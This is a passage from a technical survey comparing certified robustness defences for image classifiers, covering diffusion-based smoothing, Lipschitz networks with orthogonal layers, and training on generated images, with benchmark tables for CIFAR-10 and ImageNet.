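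Li and colleagues had already used the same noise for every class in 2023, and compared this to a paired test in statistics. Chen and colleagues found that with this technique, as few as 8 noise levels were enough to keep the accuracy of an ordinary diffusion classifier on CIFAR-10. Sharing the noise across noise levels as well did not help further, because it does not make the difference between two classes vary less.

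Shared noise leaves the number of classes unchanged, and ImageNet has 1,000 of them. The sift-and-refine search deals with this in two stages:

1. Sift: compute the error of every remaining class at one noise level, and drop each class whose error exceeds the smallest by more than a set threshold. Repeat at a few more noise levels.
2. Refine: reset the totals, compute the errors of the surviving classes at many noise levels, and pick the class with the smallest total.

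The first stage eliminates nearly all the competing classes for an easy image but leaves more of them for a hard one. Li and colleagues had also eliminated classes in stages, but they kept a fixed number after each. For pet breeds, they tried every class 25 times, kept the best five, and tried each of those 225 more times. Chen and colleagues also tested fixed numbers, and their best schedule cut the candidates from 1,000 to 500, 80, 40 and then 1. It used 5,700 passes instead of 50,000 and had an accuracy of 59.2%, while other schedules scored as low as 54.1%.

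Chen and colleagues had proposed a different remedy in 2023, a diffusion model with one output per class, which covers all the classes in a single pass. But that model must be trained for the purpose, so the defence is no longer off-the-shelf.

On one RTX 3090 graphics card, certifying a 64 × 64 ImageNet image with 100 noise levels would take about 35 days without the search. The search reduces this to about 28 hours, compared with three and a half days for DensePure. But APNDC used 1,000 noisy copies and DensePure used 10,000, so APNDC is slower per copy, at about 100 seconds compared with about 30. At 28 hours per image, certifying the 512 test images at a single noise level would take one card more than a year and a half.

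Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method's benefits are mainly theoretical for now. They recommend the ordinary diffusion classifier for practical use, even though its certificates are much weaker. It can use both lightly and heavily noised images, and they expect it to be more robust than can currently be proved.

### Full-size ImageNet and later work

Chen and colleagues used 64 × 64 images because, they write, no conditional diffusion models existed at 256 × 256. That claim is too strong because, although the model in DDS is unconditional at that size, Li and colleagues had already built a classifier from DiT, a class-conditional model trained on ImageNet. The classifier correctly labeled 77.5% of images at 256 × 256 and 79.1% at 512 × 512, which is about as accurate as a ResNet-101, but it had no certificate.

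DiT is a poor fit for APNDC, however. It adds and removes noise in a compressed code of the image, whereas smoothing adds noise to the pixels, so a noisy copy matches no point on DiT's noise schedule. Its encoder also came from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image system, and was trained on outside images. A better candidate was the class-conditional model that Dhariwal and Nichol released in 2021, which works directly on 256 × 256 pixels. Computing time may have been the real obstacle. An image of that size has 16 times as many pixels as a 64 × 64 image, and if computing time grew in proportion, certifying one would take about 19 days.

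No certified result for a diffusion classifier at full ImageNet size seems to have appeared since. Later work has mostly made uncertified diffusion classifiers faster. *Just Leaf It* (2024) arranges the ImageNet classes in a tree and discards whole branches at a time, which cut the running time to 980 seconds with slightly better accuracy, or to 650 seconds with a loss of 1.5 points. At 650 seconds per noisy copy, a certificate from 10,000 copies would take 75 days. *BiGain* (2026) compresses the data inside the network and keeps the staged elimination of classes from Li and colleagues.

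Other researchers use diffusion models without a separate run for each class. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses them only to help train an ordinary classifier, which then runs at its usual speed. The classifier's robustness comes from adversarial training and is empirical rather than certified. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) provides certificates on ImageNet 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion-based defences, but it builds its classifier on a pretrained network's internal representation, which may introduce outside data.

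Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) present the closest certified alternative at full size in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*. Their network, rRCM, uses the noise schedule of a diffusion model but doesn't generate images. In pretraining, they add the same noise to a picture at two neighbouring strengths and train the network to give both versions similar internal representations, distinct from those of other pictures. This links very noisy images to clean ones step by step. They then fine-tune the network with labels for each σ, using the loss from Consistency, the 2020 noise-training method. The fine-tuned network labels a noisy copy in a single pass.

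On ImageNet, the larger rRCM certifies 64.0% of images at radius 0.5, 51.2% at 1.0 and 32.6% at 2.0. It takes 101 seconds per image on an A800 graphics card. Lei and colleagues report that it beats DDS, DensePure and DiffSmooth, but they ran those methods with a smaller classifier than BEiT-large and with few votes per copy. The larger rRCM trails the noise-pretrained ViT-B from 2023 by 3 to 8 points at radii up to 2.0.

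On CIFAR-10, where rRCM and APNDC can be compared directly, rRCM certifies 73.4%, 61.4%, 48.0% and 39.2% at the four usual radii. APNDC is 6 to 9 points ahead at the first three and a point behind at 1.0. It needs 10,000 passes through its network for each noisy copy, while rRCM needs one, but APNDC uses a public model as it is and rRCM has to be trained for smoothing.

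## Lipschitz networks and generated training images

A Lipschitz network has to limit sensitivity layer by layer, unlike the base classifier in randomized smoothing, so it cannot use the public classifiers from diffusion denoised smoothing (DDS). A pretrained model can still generate extra images for training.

### Layers that preserve distances

A linear layer computes Wx + b and can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a factor equal to the largest singular value of W. Dividing W by that value gives the layer a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the layer may then shrink distances in other directions. If every layer halves distances in some direction, ten layers can reduce them about a thousandfold. Two classes that differ mainly in that direction then get almost the same scores, which leaves almost no margin to certify.

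An orthogonal matrix avoids this because all its singular values are 1, so ‖Wx‖ = ‖x‖ for every x. The difficulty is keeping W orthogonal while training changes it. Many designs train an unrestricted matrix V and compute W from it with a formula that always gives an orthogonal result. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

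W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

W reverses the directions spanned by V's columns and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. For example, if V is the single column (1, 1), W turns (3, 1) into (−1, −3), which has the same length.

Making each small kernel orthogonal does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. Lai and colleagues therefore use a Fourier transform to split the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each spatial frequency, apply their formula to each of these matrices, and then transform back.

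The activation functions between the linear layers also have to preserve distances. ReLU, the usual choice, replaces negative values with zero. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but it maps both (−1, 2) and (−4, 2) to (0, 2), so a distance of 3 becomes 0. Lipschitz networks mostly use MinMax, which sorts values in pairs. It maps the same two points to (2, −1) and (2, −4), which are still 3 apart.

An inaccurate layer can invalidate a Lipschitz network's certificates. Lai and colleagues point out that some earlier orthogonal layers rely on a truncated series or a fixed number of iterations, and that the resulting layers sometimes have a Lipschitz constant above 1. The formula Lai and colleagues use needs no such approximation.

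### Why a public classifier does not fit

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that any network built from standard layers other than attention has a Lipschitz constant. But for an ordinarily trained network, the product of the layers' constants is far too loose a bound on it, and computing the exact constant is NP-hard.

A better estimate of the Lipschitz constant would help little, because ordinary training doesn't push the decision boundary away from the images. Attacks of size 0.5 reduce many undefended classifiers to almost zero accuracy, so there is almost nothing to certify at that radius. Scaling down the network's outputs doesn't help either, because it reduces the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor. Training therefore has to control the constant and widen the margins together, which in practice means starting from scratch.

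Self-attention, the operation transformers use to let one part of an image influence another, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. This rules out the ViT and BEiT classifiers that gave DDS its best results. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) tried versions of attention that do have a bound in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, but the bounds were loose and the certified accuracy was not competitive.

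### Why these networks underfit

An ordinary network can bend its decision boundary sharply around one odd training image. A 1-Lipschitz network's scores change too slowly for that, so fitting the odd image reduces the margins of its neighbours. Even a 1-Lipschitz network with many parameters may therefore fail to fit its training set.

The images don't seem to be the obstacle. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, on many standard datasets, a classifier could in principle be both correct and robust on every image. They also cite a theoretical result that a smooth classifier needs about d times as many parameters as a non-smooth one, where d is the number of input values (3,072 for CIFAR-10).

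Lai and colleagues offer a proof that limited flexibility puts a floor under the training loss. The loss they analyse is 1 for a wrong answer and falls to 0 once the margin reaches τ. With high probability, and apart from a small sampling term, it is at least

P_e − 2ℜ, where ℜ ≤ (L/τ) · (average of ‖x‖)

Here P_e is the error rate, L is the Lipschitz constant, and ℜ measures how well networks of this kind can fit random labels. A smaller L lowers the upper bound on ℜ and so raises the floor. The proof supports the general idea but explains little about real networks. A CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean norm of roughly 30, so with L = 1 the guaranteed floor stays below zero unless τ exceeds about 60, whereas certifying a radius of 108/255 needs a margin of only about 0.6.

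The experimental evidence is stronger. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reports that enlarging the best Lipschitz network of the time brought diminishing returns beyond about a dozen blocks. At that size, the network still lacked the capacity to overfit CIFAR-10's training set.

### LiResNet, BRONet and LipNeXt

That network was LiResNet, which Hu, Zou and their co-authors designed in 2023 to make depth useful. Ordinary deep networks use residual blocks, which compute x + g(x), where g is a small network. If g has constant K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K, which is exact only when g's output points in the same direction as x. Suppose K is 1 and g's output is perpendicular to x, as random vectors nearly are in high dimensions. The block then lengthens x by a factor of about 1.4, but the bound is 2. Over twelve such blocks, the bound becomes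 64 times too large.

LiResNet makes g a single convolution with no activation inside it. The whole block is then one linear operation, whose constant a program can estimate closely, and the activation comes afterwards. LiResNet does not force its layers to be orthogonal. Its loss instead includes the Lipschitz bound, so training itself keeps the bound small:

−log [exp(f_y) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ + εᵢKᵢ)]

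Here f_y is the score of the correct class, and Kᵢ bounds how fast class i can gain on it. The loss gives each wrong class the advantage that an attacker could provide within a distance εᵢ. εᵢ is the radius already certified against class i, up to a set maximum, and is zero for the correct class. Earlier losses of this kind penalized only the closest competing class. On Tiny-ImageNet, a benchmark with 200 classes, that class changed from one epoch to the next for over 30% of images early in training, so progress against one class could undo progress against another.

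Increasing LiResNet's depth from 6 blocks to 18 raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65.5% to 66.6% at radius 36/255. A plain convolutional network got worse at 12 blocks and failed to train at 18. LiResNet also gave the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet, with a certified accuracy of 35.0%. Certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute.

BRONet, from Lai and colleagues, replaces most of LiResNet's convolutions with the orthogonal layers described above. It also changes the loss to

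−T(1 − p)^β · log p

where p is the probability of the correct class after the program subtracts a fixed amount from that class's score, and T is a scaling constant. With β = 5, the factor (1 − p)^β is 0.03 at p = 0.5 and 0.00001 at p = 0.9. Images that already have wide margins therefore stop influencing training, which leaves the network's limited capacity for the others. On ImageNet, the new loss accounts for 1.3 of BRONet's 2.3-point gain over a retrained LiResNet. The new layers account for 0.5, and a different pooling step for the rest.

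LipNeXt (Hu et al., ICLR 2026) drops the separate matrix V and trains the orthogonal matrix directly. Each update multiplies it by exp(A), a small rotation. Because A is small, I + A + A²/2 usually approximates exp(A) accurately enough and takes little computation. Errors still accumulate, so after every epoch LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it does nothing but shift the image and possibly flip its sign. They therefore use plain shifts, moving a sixteenth of the channels one pixel in each of four directions. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 73.2% to 53.6%. These simpler operations allowed Hu and colleagues to train networks with one and two billion parameters.

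The table gives results, in percent, on CIFAR-10 for networks trained without generated images. Lai and colleagues retrained the LiResNet in the table, which is a larger version from 2023 with extra dense layers.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | r = 36/255 | r = 72/255 | r = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
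| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

At similar sizes, the three designs are within 1.4 points of each other at the smallest radius. Progress has been uneven across radii. AOL, a network from 2022, certifies 49.0% at a radius of 108/255, more than any of the three, though its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

### Training on images from a generator

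A diffusion model can enlarge the training set of any of these networks. For CIFAR-10, the most widely reused procedure comes from the 2023 recipe of Hu and colleagues:

1. Train a class-conditional diffusion model on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.
2. Generate millions of new images and label each with the class requested from the model.
3. Score each image with a separate pretrained classifier, and discard the 20% that look least like their labels.
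4. Train the Lipschitz network on batches with three generated images for every real one.

The generator plays no part once training ends, so bad generated images can lower accuracy but cannot make a certificate false.

The gains on CIFAR-10 are large. These are the results for BRONet and the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt, in percent.

| Network | Generated images | Clean | r = 36/255 | r = 72/255 | r = 108/255 |
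|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| BRONet | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |

At radius 36/255, BRONet gains 7.7 points from generated images and LipNeXt gains 6.0. Both gains exceed the 3.4-point gap between the retrained LiResNet and the larger LipNeXt without generated images. The images also reduce the differences between designs. When trained on them, LiResNet reaches 78.1%, only 1.1 points behind this LipNeXt. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reaches 81.7%.

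The gains grow with the radius, to about 12 points at 108/255. In SmoothAdv, the gains from extra photographs shrank as the radius grew, but mostly at larger radii. Unlike SmoothAdv, a Lipschitz network adds no noise that could hide image detail.

BRONet's comparison is not perfectly controlled. In the runs with generated images, Lai and colleagues turned off weight decay, which penalises large weights. They also kept 256 real images in each batch and added 768 generated ones, so every training step processed four times as many images. Some of the gain may come from this extra computation.

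On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues added 2 million generated images and mixed them equally with real ones. The table compares the results at radius 36/255, in percent, with those of the largest LipNeXt models.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 | 40.3 |
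| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 |

The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has a certified accuracy half a point higher than that of BRONet trained with generated images, but it has about 23 times as many parameters. A defender can therefore reach roughly the same certified accuracy with either a much larger network or a generator. Hu and colleagues report no ImageNet result for LipNeXt trained with generated images, so it is unknown whether the two gains would add up.

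### Four networks in two norms

*On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of generated images more cleanly, by testing four Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. The images came from an elucidating diffusion model (EDM), which has an improved training and sampling procedure. In runs with generated data, 70% of the images in each epoch were generated. Every epoch had 50,000 images with or without generated data, so the generated images replaced real ones and added no computation.

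Two of the networks, LOT and GloroNet, provide ℓ2 certificates. LOT uses orthogonal convolutions, and GloroNet is a LiResNet. The other two, ℓ∞-dist Net and SortNet, are built to be 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single colour value. Their certificates cover changes of up to 8/255 in every value at once, which can have an ℓ2 norm as large as 1.74. The table shows each network's best certified accuracy in percent.

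| Network | Norm and radius | Without generated images | With generated images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | ℓ2, 36/255 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 4.5 |
| GloroNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 2.9 |
| ℓ∞-dist Net | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 34.3 | 37.5 | 3.3 |
| SortNet | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.7 | 41.8 | 2.1 |

All four networks improve. Altstidl and colleagues ran each configuration only once and estimate that a different random seed or a small change in settings can shift a result by 0.5 to 1 point. The gains are larger than that, but the differences between the networks may not be.

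The gains are smaller than BRONet's, perhaps because these networks have less capacity to make use of the images. Capacity mattered in the 2023 recipe, whose additional dense layers raised LiResNet's certified accuracy by 2.3 points without generated images, from 66.9% to 69.2%. When both versions trained on images from the same older generator, the layers added 5.6 points, from 70.0% to 75.6%.

Longer training also helps mainly when generated images are available. Training the largest LOT network for 600 epochs instead of 200 raised its accuracy from 67.6% to 69.1% with generated images, but left it almost unchanged, at 64.4%, without them. Adding more than about one million generated images made almost no difference, whereas in adversarial training others had found a further gain of about 2.5 points between one million and 100 million.

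These benefits may not extend to certified training in general. Altstidl and colleagues also tried MTL-IBP, which obtains certificates by tracking the range of values each layer could produce. Its certified accuracy fell from 35.1% without generated images to zero with 5 million, while its accuracy on ordinary images rose to about 95%. This suggests that the training settings no longer enforced robustness, not that the generated images themselves were harmful.

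### Whether generated images are extra data

The answer depends partly on what the generator learned from and partly on whether another model selected its output.

| Generated images used for | Generator's training images | Filter | Outside photographs involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, CIFAR-10 (2023) | CIFAR-10 | None mentioned | No |
| Four networks, CIFAR-10 (2024) | CIFAR-10 | None | No |
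| 2023 recipe, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | ResNeXt | Yes, through the filter |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 (2026) | CIFAR-10 | ResNeXt | Yes, through the filter |
| BRONet, CIFAR-10 (2025) | Probably CIFAR-10 | Yes, probably ResNeXt | Probably, through the filter |
| BRONet, ImageNet (2025) | Not stated, probably ImageNet | None mentioned | Unclear |

The ResNeXt in the third and fourth rows is a large convolutional network that other researchers pretrained on 940 million images from outside the benchmark. Hu and colleagues retrained only its last layer on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt reuses the images that Hu and colleagues selected. The 4 million images BRONet uses for CIFAR-10 also came from filtered public collections, and Lai and colleagues name the 2023 recipe as one source.

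This filtering adds no outside photographs to the training set, but the classifier used to select the generated images was trained on such photographs. If a diffusion model generates something like a car instead of the requested truck, a classifier trained on a wide range of vehicles is more likely to detect the error. By a strict definition, the best CIFAR-10 results therefore use extra data.

The filter helps little on CIFAR-10, however. With equal numbers of real and generated images, it raised certified accuracy from 76.1% to 76.5%. Training without any generated images gave 69.2%, so nearly all of the gain came from the generated images rather than the filter. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and more mislabelled generated images, the filter added 1.2 points. Altstidl and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their million images at random from a larger set, and still found gains.

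Lai and colleagues generated BRONet's ImageNet images at 512 × 512 pixels with EDM2, a later version of EDM. They do not say what EDM2 was trained on, but it is best known for generating ImageNet pictures, so it was probably trained on the ImageNet training set. At this size, EDM2 operates on a compressed representation of the image, as DiT does, and the encoder that produces this representation may have been trained on outside images.

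Researchers disagree about whether generated images count as extra data, even when the generator was trained only on the benchmark and no filter was used. In the LiResNet paper, Hu and colleagues write "no external data used", since the generator was trained only on the training set and could not reveal anything about the test images. The best argument for their view is that DDS with a Wide-ResNet counts as using no extra data, even though its denoiser is a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. It would be inconsistent to count the same model as extra data when it generates training images instead of denoising test images.

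The opposing argument is that comparisons can be unfair, because a network trained with generated images has benefited from a second trained model and the computation it required, and the parameter counts in published tables leave that model out. Lai and colleagues retrained LiResNet without generated images because a comparison with its published results would have been unfair. The LipNeXt paper presents its results from training with generated images under the heading of extra data. Altstidl and colleagues recommend that benchmarks distinguish methods that use generated images from those that use only the original dataset.

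Both arguments are sound because they concern different resources. A table could have one column for outside photographs and another for a pretrained generator. The 2024 gains of 2 to 5 points would have a mark only in the generator column, while the CIFAR-10 results of LipNeXt and probably BRONet would have marks in both columns.

### How generated images can help without new information

Even a generator trained only on CIFAR-10 can help, because the Lipschitz network does not extract all the information in the original photographs. The diffusion model learns from them differently, and its samples contain some of what it learned, such as how a truck looks from angles between those in the training set.

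In the LipNeXt paper, Hu and colleagues attribute the benefit of generated images to a reduction in robust overfitting, in which a network's robustness on its training images does not carry over to new ones. A network trained on millions of different images is much less able to fit its margins to individual pictures. The paper's CIFAR-10 results without generated images are consistent with this explanation. Increasing LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters raises clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowers certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues report that certified accuracy keeps falling beyond that size as clean accuracy rises.

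Other evidence complicates this explanation. Altstidl and colleagues looked for robust overfitting, usually defined as a decline in robust accuracy late in training, and found that accuracy at the last epoch was never more than half a point below the best. They did find that generated images narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, and that networks whose gap narrowed more usually gained more. In SortNet, for example, removing dropout, a technique that limits overfitting, widened the gap from 4 to 13 points and lowered certified accuracy from 39.7% to 37.4%. With generated images, SortNet did better without dropout, reaching 41.7%.

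In their 2023 recipe, Hu and colleagues propose nearly the opposite explanation, based on underfitting. They argue that a Lipschitz network uses up much of its capacity on the odd and ambiguous pictures in real training sets, whereas generated images are easier to classify and leave more capacity for widening the margins on typical images. Consistent with this, training accuracy rose faster on generated images, and a network trained only on them certified 75.4% of test images, compared with 69.2% for one trained only on real images. Mixing the two gave 78.1%, so the real images still contributed something the generated ones lacked.

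The explanations are compatible, because a network can fail to fit its hardest training images while fitting its margins too closely to the easy ones. Overfitting better explains why larger networks gain more from generated images, since extra capacity should by itself relieve underfitting. Overfitting is also consistent with the results on ImageNet, which has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10. BRONet gains only 3.1 points from generated images on ImageNet, and LipNeXt continues to improve without them as it grows from one billion to two billion parameters.

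## Comparing defences that used the same data

Published tables usually rank certified defences together even when they were trained on different images. The two main tables here group defences by training data first. Defences trained on generated images have their own group because researchers disagree about whether such images count as extra data. "Partly" in the off-the-shelf column means that the defence combines an unchanged public diffusion model with a classifier trained or fine-tuned for the defence.

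### CIFAR-10

The figures are certified accuracies in percent, and the smoothing results use the best σ at each radius. Papers on Lipschitz networks report other radii, but certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows, so their results still bound the accuracy at the radii compared here. For example, the largest LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at radius 0.14 and 68.6% at 0.28, so its accuracy at 0.25 lies between those two figures.

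| Data | Defence | Off-the-shelf | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark only | SmoothAdv (2019) | No | 67.4 | 57.6 | 47.8 | 38.3 |
| | DRT (2021) | No | 70.4 | 60.2 | 50.5 | 39.8 |
| | Boosting (2022) | No | 70.6 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 38.8 |
| | DDS, Wide-ResNet (2022) | Yes | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| | DDS, fine-tuned Wide-ResNet (2022) | Partly | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
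| | DiffSmooth (2023) | Partly | 72.0 | 62.8 | 51.2 | 41.2 |
| | APNDC (2024) | Yes | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | 38.2 |
| | rRCM (2025) | No | 73.4 | 61.4 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| | DDS, adversarial noise (2025) | Partly | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |
| | LipNeXt, 64 million parameters (2026) | No | 59.2–71.2 | ≤ 45.9 | n/a | n/a |
| Plus generated images | BRONet (2025) | No | 67.4–78.3 | ≤ 54.5 | n/a | n/a |
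| | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters (2026) | No | 68.6–81.7 | ≤ 55.8 | n/a | n/a |
| Outside images | SmoothAdv (2019) | No | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |
| | DDS, ViT (2022) | Yes | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| | DDS, fine-tuned ViT (2022) | Partly | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| | DensePure, ViT (2022) | Yes | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| | DiffSmooth (2023) | Partly | 76.2 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 43.6 |
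| | FT-CADIS (2024) | Partly | 80.3 | 68.4 | 54.5 | 39.9 |

Among defences that used only the benchmark's images, APNDC leads by 5.5 points at radius 0.25 and 6.9 at 0.5. At 0.75 it is level with the small classifier fine-tuned on adversarial noise in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. At 1.0 that classifier is 8.4 points ahead. Six other defences in this group, including APNDC, score between 38.2% and 41.2% at that radius, so their order is mostly due to chance.

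DRT leads APNDC at radius 1.0 by 39.8% to 38.2%, but this gap is smaller than the standard error of APNDC's score, which is about 2 points. Chen and colleagues also drew only 10,000 noisy copies per image. With that many copies at σ = 0.5, at most 1.8% of an image's votes can go to other classes if it is to be certified at this radius, compared with 2.1% for the usual 100,000 copies. Judging by how quickly the accuracy of DDS falls near this radius, the smaller sample lowered APNDC's score by about one point. Clean accuracy also differs greatly, at 77.3% for APNDC and 56.1% for DRT.

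Among defences that used outside images, FT-CADIS scores highest at the two smaller radii and DiffSmooth at the two larger ones. The best score in this group is within 3 points of the best score from defences that used only benchmark data at every radius, and the latter is higher at every radius except 0.75. Most of these leading scores come from about 500 test images, so none of the gaps clearly reflects a real difference.

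The Lipschitz networks trained with generated images are harder to compare. Interpolating between LipNeXt's two nearest results gives a certified accuracy of about 72% at radius 0.25, close to that of the noise-trained networks that used neither generated nor outside images. At radius 0.5, LipNeXt certifies at most 55.8%, which is below Boosting's result. LipNeXt's generated images also passed through a filter trained on outside photographs, and BRONet's probably did too.

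### Full-size ImageNet

| Data | Defence | Off-the-shelf | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark only | DRT (2021) | No | 46.8 | 44.4 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| | Boosting (2022) | No | 57.0 | 44.6 | 38.4 | 28.6 | 21.2 |
| | DDS, Wide-ResNet (2022) | Yes | 57 | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| | DensePure, Wide-ResNet (2022) | Yes | 66 | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |
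| | DiffSmooth, ResNet-50 (2023) | Partly | 59.2 | 48.2 | 39.6 | 31.0 | 22.4 |
| | Noise-pretrained ViT-L (2023) | No | 73.6 | 64.6 | 53.7 | 41.5 | 27.5 |
| | rRCM (2025) | No | 64.0 | 51.2 | n/a | 32.6 | n/a |
| | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters (2026) | No | 22.4–41.2 | 22.4 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Plus generated images | BRONet (2025) | No | ≤ 40.7 | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Outside images | DDS, BEiT (2022) | Yes | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
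| | DensePure, BEiT (2022) | Yes | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
| | DiffSmooth, BEiT (2023) | Partly | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 24.8 |
| | FT-CADIS, ViT-B (2024) | Partly | 71.9 | 60.1 | 46.4 | 39.4 | n/a |
| | DDS, adversarial noise, BEiT-v2 (2025) | Partly | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

The noise-pretrained ViT-L is first in the benchmark-only group at every radius, but the order below it depends on the radius. DRT is 10 points behind Boosting at radius 0.5, level with it at 1.0, and ahead from 1.5 onwards.

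Among defences that used outside images, DensePure leads at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. The BEiT-v2 result is higher at 1.5 and 3.0, but it comes from only 100 images. DensePure's lead over the ViT-L shrinks from 4.2 points at radius 0.5 to 0.7 at 2.0, and the ViT-L is ahead by 1.7 at 3.0. These leading results date from 2022 and 2023, and no later result in the table clearly beats them.

The evidence is most limited for defences that are fully off-the-shelf and used only ImageNet's own images. Their two scores in the table, both from Wide-ResNets, cover a single radius and probably come from about 100 test images.

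LipNeXt's 22.4% at radius 1.0 is 8 points higher than LiResNet's 14.2%, but only about a third of the ViT-L's score.

### One radius at three resolutions

APNDC's ImageNet results are missing from the table because Chen and colleagues tested it on 64 × 64 images, and ℓ2 radii aren't directly comparable across image sizes. If an attacker spreads a perturbation of ℓ2 size 1.0 evenly over an image's d colour values, each value changes by 1/√d, which is smaller in larger images.

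| Image size | Colour values | Change per value | In steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 0.018 | 4.6 |
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 0.009 | 2.3 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.0026 | 0.66 |

At full size, the change is smaller than one intensity step in an 8-bit image. Enlarging an image k times in each direction turns every pixel into k² copies, so the same visible change has k times the ℓ2 size. A perturbation of ℓ2 size 1.0 at 64 × 64 therefore corresponds to one of about 3.5 at 224 × 224.

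This calculation can be done for three noise-trained methods with results at both image sizes. The figures are certified accuracies in percent, from Chen and colleagues for the small images and Carlini and colleagues for the full-size ones.

| Method | 64 × 64, r = 1.0 | Full size, r = 1.0 | Full size, r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 17.0 | 43.0 | 20.0 |
| Consistency | 16.6 | 44.0 | 17.0 |
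| MACER | 11.3 | 43.0 | 14.0 |

Scores on the small images are close to the full-size scores at radius 3.0 and far below those at radius 1.0. For example, APNDC certifies 32.8% of the small images at radius 1.0, while the ViT-L certifies 64.6% of the full-size images at that radius and 27.5% at radius 3.0. The comparison with radius 3.0 is fairer, though still rough.

### Three runs of the same defence

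DDS certifies 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 in the original paper and 74.0% in the DensePure rerun by Xiao and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, the scores are 76.7% and 73.8%. The rerun used only 500 test images from each benchmark. Both gaps are 2.9 points, or at most about one and a half standard errors, so the choice of test images could explain them.

It can't explain the gaps at larger radii. Sun and colleagues ran DDS a third time in 2025 for their work on Dual Randomized Smoothing. The table compares the three runs at the same noise levels, with the same types of diffusion model and classifier. The image counts marked "about" are inferred from the precision of the published figures.

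| | Original (2022) | DensePure rerun (2022) | Dual Smoothing rerun (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25** | | | |
| Test images | 10,000 | 500 | About 10,000 |
| Noisy copies | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Clean | 88.1 | 88.0 | 86.6 |
| r = 0.5 | 63.0 | 56.2 | 57.0 |
| r = 0.75 | 45.3 | 41.6 | 35.3 |
| **ImageNet, σ = 0.5** | | | |
| Test images | 1,000 | 500 | About 500 |
| Noisy copies | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
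| Clean | 77.1 | 77.2 | 74.4 |
| r = 0.5 | 67.8 | 71.8 | 64.4 |
| r = 1.0 | 54.3 | 59.8 | 52.4 |
| r = 1.5 | 38.1 | 47.0 | 34.8 |

On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, both reruns are at least 6 points below the original. The 2025 rerun seems to have used the whole test set, so an unlucky subset is not the reason. It used fewer noisy copies, but that accounts for only about one point at this radius. The effect is much larger at 0.75, which is close to the largest radius that σ = 0.25 can certify. Some detail of the implementation probably differs, but none of the papers identifies it.

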